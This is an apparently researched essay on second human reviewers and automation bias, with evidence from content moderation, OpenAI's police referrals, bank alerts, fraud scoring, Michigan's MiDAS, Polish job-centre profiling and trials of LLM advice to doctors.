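Experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's verdict on the person judging the post, which Meta's records can't. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) had 480 online workers each read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The workers guessed what share of people would call each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges: up to 25%, 25–50%, 50–75%, and above 75%. The researchers had established the right answers by asking 54 other people to rate each comment.

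Some workers saw only the comment, while others also saw a classifier's prediction. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong, and it chose the right range for only 37.5% of all the comments used. The researchers told workers that the classifier was "not entirely reliable".

Workers who saw the classifier's prediction gave the same answer 54% of the time, compared with 43% for workers who didn't see it. Their accuracy was 52.5%, not significantly different from the other group's 54.4%. Seeing the prediction made workers more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely offset each other in the average.

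The published averages for agreement and accuracy show how much seeing the prediction shifted workers' answers on comments the classifier got wrong. An answer that matches a correct prediction counts towards both averages, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the classifier's mistakes. On those comments, workers who didn't see the prediction gave the right answer about 18 percentage points more often than the classifier's wrong one. Workers who saw it gave the wrong answer about 2 points more often than the right one.

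The classifier's influence did not lead to more false accusations. Workers judged 16% of harmless comments toxic when they saw the prediction and 18% when they did not. They missed 32% of toxic comments with the prediction and 28% without it. Neither difference was significant. The classifier missed toxic comments more often than it flagged harmless ones, so a worker who followed it would tend to be lenient. In a queue that contains only flagged posts, every mistake by the classifier is a false flag, so the same willingness to follow it would lead to wrongful removals.

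Workers spent longer on each comment when they saw the prediction (11.9 seconds) than when they didn't (10.2 seconds), so they weren't simply copying it. Presumably they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Highlighting the words behind the prediction removed this delay but didn't make workers more accurate. When they saw highlighted words without a prediction, they marked fewer harmless comments as toxic but missed more toxic ones, perhaps because they paid less attention to the rest of the text.

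Written explanations may help more. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) showed people explanations of the social prejudice a post implied. On difficult toxic posts, expert-written explanations improved performance by 7.2%, compared with 2.4% for machine-written ones. The machine sometimes missed the prejudice, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its explanation could then be counterproductive.

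Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, which favours having two reviewers. If 30% of reviewers would remove a certain joke, two who decide separately would both vote to remove it only 9% of the time, which protects the user from one reviewer's unusual taste. A second reviewer offers much less protection when the joke uses slang that neither reviewer understands.

Professional moderators might do better than these workers, who had no training and saw each comment without the surrounding conversation. But the workers knew that the classifier was unreliable and saw it fail often, whereas a moderator using accurate software has fewer reasons to doubt it.

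### Appeals as a second review

An appeal brings in a second reviewer only after the harm has happened, and only if the user asks. Appeals can work very well for users who make them. In one case, Meta put a Facebook image that broke no rule in a matching bank, a collection that its software uses to find and remove identical copies. According to the Oversight Board, users appealed 215 of the resulting removals, and reviewers reversed 210 of them.

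Meta later accepted that none of these removals should stand, so the five failed appeals look like cases where a reviewer confirmed a false flag. If so, reviewers confirmed this flag about 2% of the time, far less often than in most of the experiments with single reviewers. But this rate comes from a single image, which was probably easy to judge.

Meta reversed the other removals, along with the penalties on users' accounts, only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The 210 successful appeals had not prompted Meta to do so, even though they all concerned the same image. Likewise, a seller who wins his appeal at the invented marketplace would not help other sellers with the same innocent pattern of sales unless somebody used his case to correct the software.

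A 98% reversal rate for one image is informative, but the rate for a whole platform is much harder to interpret. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wronged users appeal, and 24 win. Another 30 users who did break the rules also appeal, and six win. The platform has reversed 50% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong, and 76 wrongly removed posts are still down. If 60 more rule-breakers had appealed and lost, the reversal rate would have been 25%, with the same flags and reviewers.

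The number of restored posts is also an unreliable measure of mistakes, because Meta restores some posts when circumstances change. Both appeals and restored posts fell after Meta's changes in early 2025, but Meta was also removing fewer posts, so users had less to appeal.

### From a chat to the police

AI companies also review their users' conversations and can report the most serious cases to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that starts when software flags an account or conversation, using classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known material. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass it on for closer review.

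Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In August 2025 it had described a simpler arrangement, in which a small trained team reviewed such conversations and could refer imminent threats to the police (quoted by Al-Sibai in the magazine Futurism).

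The later stage adds context and different expertise, which a second reviewer looking at the same screen would not, but the investigator knows that a colleague considered the case serious. OpenAI's description also doesn't specify whether two people must agree before it contacts the police. That matters because contacting the police can lead to a visit from armed officers, which can't be reversed on appeal as a ban can.

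### Tumbler Ridge: a confirmed flag that never reached the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Some saw a possible real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian police, but others doubted that the case met the company's standard for a referral. OpenAI's leadership decided not to refer the case, and the company banned the account.

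On 10 February 2026, police say, the same user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school. OpenAI then discovered that the user had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban.

Reviewers read the flagged messages and confirmed that they broke OpenAI's rules, but disagreed about whether to refer the case to the police. The company required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm for a referral. With a dozen reviewers split, the outcome depended on the rule for settling disagreements. OpenAI would have called the police if one worried reviewer had been enough to trigger a referral, but a single dissenter would have prevented the call if all twelve had needed to agree.

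Who settled the disagreement is now before the courts. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and public policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations played any part and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. The allegation is unproven, but it describes the kind of conflict that the Oversight Board wanted to prevent at Meta when it recommended separating reviewers from the policy team.

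The attack doesn't prove that the original decision was unreasonable. It happened eight months after the flag, so it is hard to call the threat "imminent" at the time. The public also doesn't know how many other users wrote similar things that summer and harmed nobody. A rule that would have sent the police to this user might also have sent them to many of those others.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) explained that a user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer the case. She wrote that under the new criteria, the company would report the account it had banned in June 2025. The change in criteria would therefore alter the result for the same messages, regardless of how many people reviewed them.

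The pressure on reviewers has probably also changed since Tumbler Ridge. Fear of missing an attacker could lead both reviewers to refer a harmless user, such as a novelist writing a violent scene.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. If Brinsa (2026) is right in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed even less. Brinsa, a consultant who writes critically about chatbots, counts two referrals in six weeks and no published threshold for either.

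OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. If these give only the number of referrals, a rise could mean that reviewers are finding more people who are dangerous or reporting more who are harmless. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to learn from the police which referrals proved unfounded. It would also need to re-examine a random sample of the cases its reviewers dismissed, because otherwise it would learn of a missed threat only after an attack.

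## Fraud, benefit and money-laundering alerts

Banks also struggle to learn from the cases their reviewers dismiss. Their software raises an alert, the industry's word for a flag, when a payment looks like fraud or money laundering or a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. At a typical bank, an analyst closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. After the investigator examines the case, a compliance officer decides whether to report the customer to the authorities.

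The first analyst has to work fast. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), monitoring by fixed rules tends to produce many alerts that rarely lead to a report but still take time to review and document.

### Alerts that nobody sees again

At the marketplace, both reviewers decide whether the seller broke the rules. The bank's first analyst only decides whether a case deserves more work. Passing on an innocent customer's case does him little harm, because the investigator who takes it over has more time and can look at more records.

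If a bank analyst closes an alert, however, nobody may ever look at it again. The marketplace has the same gap, since its second reviewer sees only confirmed cases. Removing the gap would require two people to review every flag. Wrongly closed alerts are harder to find at a bank because analysts close most alerts and few of the closed ones involve real violations.

Suppose a bank gets 1,000 alerts in a month, of which 50 concern real money laundering. The first analyst passes on 45 of these and 95 of the innocent ones, and closes the other 860, including five real cases. If a manager re-examines a random 5% of the closed alerts, or 43, she will find none of the five in about three months out of four.

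Closures need even more attention if software makes them. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), a researcher who works for a bank tested language models on invented customers and public sanctions lists. The models left far less work for second-level staff than a fixed rule that applied the same policy, but they cleared about 2% of the listed people whom the rule escalated. They passed a preregistered safety test only because of a data error, which the fixed rule exposed. The researcher concludes that people should review the cases a model clears rather than those it escalates, but checking every clearance would use up much of the time the models save.

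Better detection can spare innocent customers from false alerts without extra reviewers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three full-time analysts worked with it for a month. It produced 302 alerts, up from 211 a month under the older rules, and the share that were justified rose from 61% to over 89%. False alerts therefore fell from about 82 a month to about 33.

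A language model also wrote an explanation of why each account looked risky. The analysts said the explanations reduced their mental effort and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor. The explanations may also have made alerts harder to dismiss, because they presented the case against the customer. If the analysts' own verdicts determined which alerts counted as justified, some of the rise to 89% could be due to the explanations persuading them.

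### Fraud analysts with and without a score

Two experiments tested how a fraud score affects professional analysts and got opposite results. Both used the same three analysts and real purchases from the same online retailer. The retailer's software scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. It generally approves those under 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), half of the purchases were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts refer doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. In both experiments, the analysts judged some purchases without the score and then others with it.

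| | Half fraudulent, no score | Half fraudulent, score shown | 15% fraudulent, no score | 15% fraudulent, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Honest purchases declined | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| Frauds declined | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Average time per purchase | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

Analysts were faster with the score in both experiments, but their accuracy fell in the first and rose in the second. The evidence for the fall is weaker (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the first experiment's unrealistically high fraud rate may have hurt the analysts' performance, because they were used to seeing far less fraud. But the rate was the same with and without the score, so it alone doesn't explain why accuracy fell with the score. Practice or tiredness could also have affected either result, since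 there were three analysts and the stages came in a fixed order.

An analyst could exceed 82% accuracy without stopping any fraud. If 15% of purchases are fraudulent, an analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time.

Neither experiment tested how analysts respond to a high-confidence score that is wrong. The scores they saw came from the range where the software's predictions were uncertain. The retailer would normally have declined a purchase with a score equivalent to the marketplace's 93 before any analyst saw it.

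Jesus and colleagues also found that pairs of analysts gave the same answer on 77% of shared purchases without the score and on 63% with it, which is about what chance alone would produce. This would favour paired review, because seeing the same score might be expected to make people agree more, including when they are wrong. But the comparison used at most about 25 purchases in each stage, and they suspect that the small number helped to produce the difference.

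Both teams then added explanations listing the six facts that had most influenced the score. In the first experiment, accuracy recovered to between 57% and 60%, not a significant improvement. In the second, explanations slowed the analysts down without making them more accurate. Explanations made from randomly chosen facts worked about as well as real ones. Even so, analysts said they were sure of their decision 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. Explanations could therefore make two reviewers more confident without making either more accurate.

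### When the score replaces the second look

The senior analyst in the second experiment was hypothetical. Analysts referred 5.9% of purchases to this colleague when they didn't have the score and 2.2% when they did. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each referral as ten minutes, so fewer referrals accounted for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. Analysts spent only about six seconds less on their own decisions.

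When the first reviewer decides whether a case gets a second review, a score can therefore lead to many fewer second reviews. The experiment can't show whether this did harm, because Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed the senior analyst was always right. Neither experiment compared one reviewer with two on the same purchases.

The error rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of adding a second analyst. Among 1,000 purchases at the real fraud rate, 850 are honest and 150 are fraudulent. One analyst who sees the score declines about 102 honest purchases and 74 frauds. If two analysts judged independently and both had to agree to decline, they would decline about 12 honest purchases and 36 frauds. The second analyst would therefore prevent about 90 wrong declines but let about 38 more frauds through.

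Amarasinghe and colleagues put the retailer's loss from a missed fraud at three times the purchase price, including the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They put the loss from declining an honest purchase at 0.8 times the price, because the buyer may pay another way and will probably come back. If every purchase cost the same, the second analyst would save the retailer the price of 72 purchases but cost it the price of 114, plus her wages. If the analysts' verdicts were equally correlated on fraudulent and honest purchases, the retailer would lose less but still lose money overall.

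These weights cover only the retailer's losses. At these error rates, a second reviewer is worthwhile if a wrongful decision does more than about 42% as much harm as a missed fraud. For the retailer, a wrongful decision does 27% as much harm. That percentage would be far higher for a government agency that fines innocent people and takes their wages.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to identify fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefit and to set their penalties. According to Government Technology, the penalties were four times the amount in question, the highest in the United States, and the agency collected them by seizing wages and tax refunds. A state report described MiDAS as designed to operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer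 failures* (2016).

Staff were involved in some of the cases, which the agency later reviewed separately. The results appear in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency originally made the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

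An earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases had found an error rate of 93%, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator may mean that staff stopped many false flags. But cases did not go to investigators at random, and the ones they received may have contained stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The comparison also excluded cases that people had already appealed. Even in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, though they had not intended to commit fraud.

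The agency reversed almost 10,000 findings even though staff had been involved in making them. Many of these cases had also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Human involvement was therefore more than a formality, but it still left many false accusations in place.

The main reason for the reversals was a faulty way of checking whether people had been employed while claiming benefit. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. It published this figure in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had reviewed about half of the cases involving staff.

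For example, suppose a cook earns 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefit for the other eight weeks. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages are 500 dollars a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. If two investigators both accepted the average, both would confirm the false flag. They could make this mistake without trusting the computer too much, because averaging was the agency's own practice. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it. To clear the cook, the investigators would need her weekly wages from her employer, and the agency often had difficulty getting these records.

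In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the relevant information arrived after the original decision. A second reviewer working from the same file on the same day would have missed those facts too, unless she contacted the claimant or waited for a reply.

The agency also had a financial incentive to find fraud. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to figures cited by the Small Business Association of Michigan. This growth doesn't show that anyone pressed investigators to confirm findings, and the agency's announcements about the review don't include how much time investigators had per case.

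Since August 2015, trained staff have made all fraud decisions. A later law also prohibits the agency from finding fraud without human verification. It is hard to tell how well this works. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the cases they heard, but that figure covers every kind of decision, and people who appeal often bring facts the agency never had.

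### Why Polish clerks seldom refused

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff had the final say from the beginning. About 30% of people fell into the third profile, for those with serious difficulties such as illness or addiction, and in practice local centres had little to offer them. Someone given the wrong profile could miss out on training or other support, though they weren't being accused of anything.

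The system calculated each profile from 24 pieces of information, some of which a clerk collected in an interview. The clerk could then accept or refuse the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks refused just under one profile in 100. They refused so few mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

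Clerks had better evidence than the marketplace's reviewers because they could talk to the person concerned and might learn something the system did not take into account. But they lacked the time to act on it and the confidence that their manager would support them. A second clerk with the same workload and manager would have had the same reasons to accept the profile.

The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes clerks let through, but there is reason to suspect that mistakes were common. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), a statistical analysis of the system, concludes that it didn't meet basic standards for data quality or for choosing and applying a model. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination.

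Clerks may also have disagreed with the system more often than the refusals suggest. During the interview, they had to match a person's account of the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 listed answers. A clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could perhaps choose a different answer to avoid having to refuse the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in some places treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

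The Polish experience suggests that automation bias does not fully explain low override rates. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It identifies four influences on how staff oversee such systems: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The EDPS likewise says it may be wrong to assume that human operators have the authority to decide.

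Poland decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use.

### Two officials and a bribe

Organisations also use a second signature to prevent corruption, and researchers have compared one decision-maker with two in laboratory versions of that setting. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people play a bribery game for real money. A client could offer an official a bribe, which tripled in value if the official accepted it. The official could then do the client a favour, which cost the official a little, earned the client more, and reduced other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders by even more. The same people played together for ten rounds.

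Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. Pairs who disagreed chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, either official could block the deal by insisting on the honest choice.

Officials working alone completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received the full bribe and 42% when they had to share it. If each member of a pair had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, about 6% would have gone through. Schikora thinks pairs were better at working out that a lasting corrupt relationship would pay more than taking the bribe and doing nothing in return.

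Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. Adding a second briber had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The two experiments therefore don't show that pairs are generally more or less corrupt than individuals.

They are also weak evidence about automation bias, because Schikora's officials knew what each choice would do, while a reviewer who confirms a false flag usually doesn't know it is false.

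## Trials of training and of changes to the review procedure

Reviewers who confirm a false flag usually believe it is true. An organisation can try to prevent this by training reviewers, holding them accountable, or changing what they see and when. Most experiments on these safeguards used people working alone, so they show more about how often one reviewer accepts a wrong output than about whether two reviewers accept the same wrong outputs.

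A safeguard can also reduce wrong confirmations just by making people reject more AI advice, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice, displayed in different ways, from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The published shares imply that they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. At the invented marketplace, reviewers who overrode flags at those rates would clear 78 of the 200 honest sellers and 222 of the 800 thieves.

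### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared two ways of preparing people for an automated aid's mistakes, using the simulated space capsule from the single-reviewer experiments. They warned every participant that the aid might fail, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during practice. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that this group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned.

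Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the 24 participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of the study. That is five people, so the improvement in checking is better established than any reduction in errors.

In their companion study, Bahner and colleagues trained 23 engineering students for a different kind of failure. About half practised with an aid that failed to report two of the ten faults, while the others practised with one that reported all ten. Both groups heard the same warning and then supervised the capsule for 100 minutes. During that time, the aid failed to report the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

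| Error | Practised with unreported faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little to prepare students for the first unreported fault. After that fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others on the next one. The groups were small, but a fall from 80% to 22% after a single failure is hard to attribute to chance.

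Neither experience helped students reject the wrong diagnosis. By then the aid had failed to report two faults to every student, yet about three-quarters of them still accepted its diagnosis of the third problem. They seem to have learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could misidentify one. The reverse also held in the earlier experiment, where people who had practised with wrong diagnoses did not check the capsule more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

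These experiments suggest that, to protect honest sellers, the marketplace's trainers would need to use accounts that the software had wrongly flagged. They might be tempted to use stolen accounts that it had missed, because those make memorable stories. Such cases would probably teach reviewers to distrust the absence of a flag, but reviewers never have to judge unflagged accounts.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, suggest that trust in an aid reinforces itself. Each correct diagnosis makes the operator trust the aid a little more and check it a little less. When nothing goes wrong, she is rewarded for checking less, so she continues. This could explain why experiencing a failure works better than hearing about one. Each success weakens the effect of a warning given at the start, whereas a failure interrupts the run of successes and shows the operator what can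 happen when she skips a check.

Their results support only half of this theory. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. If trust kept building as they describe, more students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after the longer run.

Explaining the mistake can also help, as it did for the crews in Skitka's flight simulator. A reviewer who understands it may know what to watch for in her own work, which she can't learn from just being told to be careful.

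A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects experts and teams as well as novices. Errors did remain in every trained group, but practice reduced specific errors in Berlin, so the conclusion is too pessimistic if it means that training is useless.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

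Many organisations would find it easier to arrange a general course on AI than practice with realistic failures. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial for doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of general AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, while the other half received recommendations without errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

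*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports results for 44 doctors. Doctors given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given faulty ones. The faulty recommendations also lowered doctors' scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning by 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

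Those averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, doctors given faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of those. The loss was probably greater among doctors who read the recommendations.

The trial can't show whether the course worked, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done much worse or just as badly. The comparison also overstates the harm of wrong advice, since the other group received correct advice. Doctors working without AI might have scored less than 90.5%.

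*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that gave trained doctors more help at the moment of decision. In the trial, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer ChatGPT model, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Some of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

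These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. I expect the traffic light to matter more, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which of the six recommendations to doubt.

The traffic light is also, in effect, a second opinion from other software. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. In real use, models trained on similar data may make the same errors, and a green light would then make both reviewers more confident in a false flag.

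### Holding reviewers to account

In the flight experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable checked more. This result is hard to apply because a manager who makes reviewers accountable can't ensure that they feel accountable.

Individual feedback had more effect in Cymek's simulated plant, where people who expected it did not reduce their effort when they had a partner. The difference may arise because professional pilots already regard the flight as their responsibility, so an announcement changes little. A reviewer with a colleague checking after her is more like the people in the plant, because she can leave work to someone else. If so, accountability may counter social loafing but do little about automation bias.

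### Showing the machine's verdict later

If a reviewer forms her first opinion before she sees the machine's verdict, the verdict can't influence that opinion. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested this idea in three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026). Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face recognition model that was right about 92.5% of the pairs.

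In one experiment, 80 people judged some pairs with the model's verdict on the screen from the start. For other pairs, they had to press a key to see the verdict, and they did so 27% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. When they chose not to see the verdict, they did better on the pairs that the model got wrong but worse on those it got right. When they chose to see it, they were more likely to agree with it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they pressed the key when they were unsure.

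In another experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict but had to ask for the similarity score behind it. They asked for the score on 20% of the pairs with wrong verdicts and 12% of those with right ones, so they had some sense of which verdicts to doubt. People who asked for the score were less likely to follow the verdict and, since most verdicts were right, made more mistakes. At the marketplace, a reviewer who opens the details because she distrusts a flag might likewise still doubt it when it is correct.

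The last experiment made 86 people decide first. They saw the model's verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and could then change their minds. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance, at the cost of more under-reliance. Their figures for this experiment point the other way:

| Final result | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
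|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 6% | 4% |
| Correct answers overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The discrepancy comes from what was counted as over-reliance. In 0.9% of all pairs, people saw a wrong verdict and accepted it, down from 2.1% when the verdict was always visible. But in another 1.9% of pairs, people made the same mistake as the model on their own, and because nothing contradicted them, they had no prompt to look again. There were only nine wrong pairs out of 120, and the difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

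This design would be a poor safeguard against false flags. Suppose a reviewer examines accounts without knowing which ones the software has flagged. If she decides that an innocent seller is a thief, she agrees with the false flag and the case closes. If she correctly decides that he is innocent, she sees the flag and can change her mind. The procedure can therefore add false confirmations but never remove any. In the face experiment, agreement with wrong verdicts rose from 26% at first to 38% at the end, while agreement with right ones rose from 89% to 96%.

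An organisation that worried more about false flags would instead ask reviewers to recheck the evidence when they agree with the software. That would take much more time, because a marketplace reviewer who confirms 860 of 1,000 flags would have to reconsider 86% of them, while Kokje's participants had to reconsider about 15% of pairs.

Kokje and colleagues also discuss a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people made choices about nutrition with an AI's help. Several designs were meant to make people think first, and people relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when explanations appeared immediately. One of these designs supplied explanations only on request, but the published results combine it with the others, so its own effect is unclear.

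### Using a second person to settle disagreements with the AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that people should not receive AI advice at all. Their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, has three steps:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's verdict, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision.
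3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and her answer becomes the decision.

Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If all the judgments are independent and both people are equally good, the chance of a correct decision is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term is the chance that the first person and the AI are both right. The second is the chance that the AI is wrong but both people are right. The third is the chance that the first person is wrong but the second person agrees with the AI's correct answer. With h at 0.7 and a at 0.8, the procedure gives the right answer in 83% of cases.

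For a person who receives AI advice, the result depends on how she handles disagreement. Let r be the chance that she adopts right advice that contradicts her, and f the chance that she adopts wrong advice that contradicts her. Her chance of ending with the correct answer is

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − h)ar

Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted 34% of the right advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice. At those rates, the person in this example gets 75% of cases right, and she loses the most accuracy by keeping her own wrong answers.

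Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgments of skin lesions, suspected fake videos, online reviews and other material. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

When the AI was wrong, the procedure with a second person was 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people working without it. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who had disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a second person may repeat the AI's mistake even without having seen its verdict.

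The gain in accuracy was also uneven. The procedure found more of the true positives, such as real cancers, in every dataset, but it correctly cleared more of the negative cases in only half of them.

This procedure would reverse the two-reviewer rule if it were applied to a queue of flags. The AI has already judged every flagged account to be a violation, so one person's confirmation is enough to close the account. The second person sees only the accounts that the first wanted to release. With two independent reviewers, the marketplace would close 150 honest accounts instead of 50.

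Hiding the flag might make reviewers less likely to confirm false flags. But each reviewer's chance of confirming a false flag would have to fall from 50% to about 29% for the procedure to close as few honest accounts as one reviewer who sees the flag.

The people in the datasets didn't know their answers would be paired with someone else's, so the results don't reflect any social loafing. In live use, a first reviewer might take less care because a colleague will settle the difficult cases. The second might stay alert because she would know that every case she receives is disputed.

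The procedure's accuracy depended heavily on who the second person was. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the second was among the most accurate third, but did about one point worse than AI advice if the second was also a weak performer. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior staff for disagreements. This would take more senior staff time under the marketplace's two-reviewer rule, which sends 86% of flags to the second reviewer.

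### Planting false flags in the queue

A marketplace can regularly expose reviewers to false flags by planting cases with known answers and telling each reviewer how they did. In the closest experiment, reported by Reichenbach and colleagues and also by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail early on were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later.

The students who experienced the early failure opened more of the necessary readings but were not measurably slower at checking. The experiment measured only checking, trust and wrong acceptances, so these students may also have rejected more correct diagnoses. The longest sessions lasted two hours, but a reviewer might need reminders for years.

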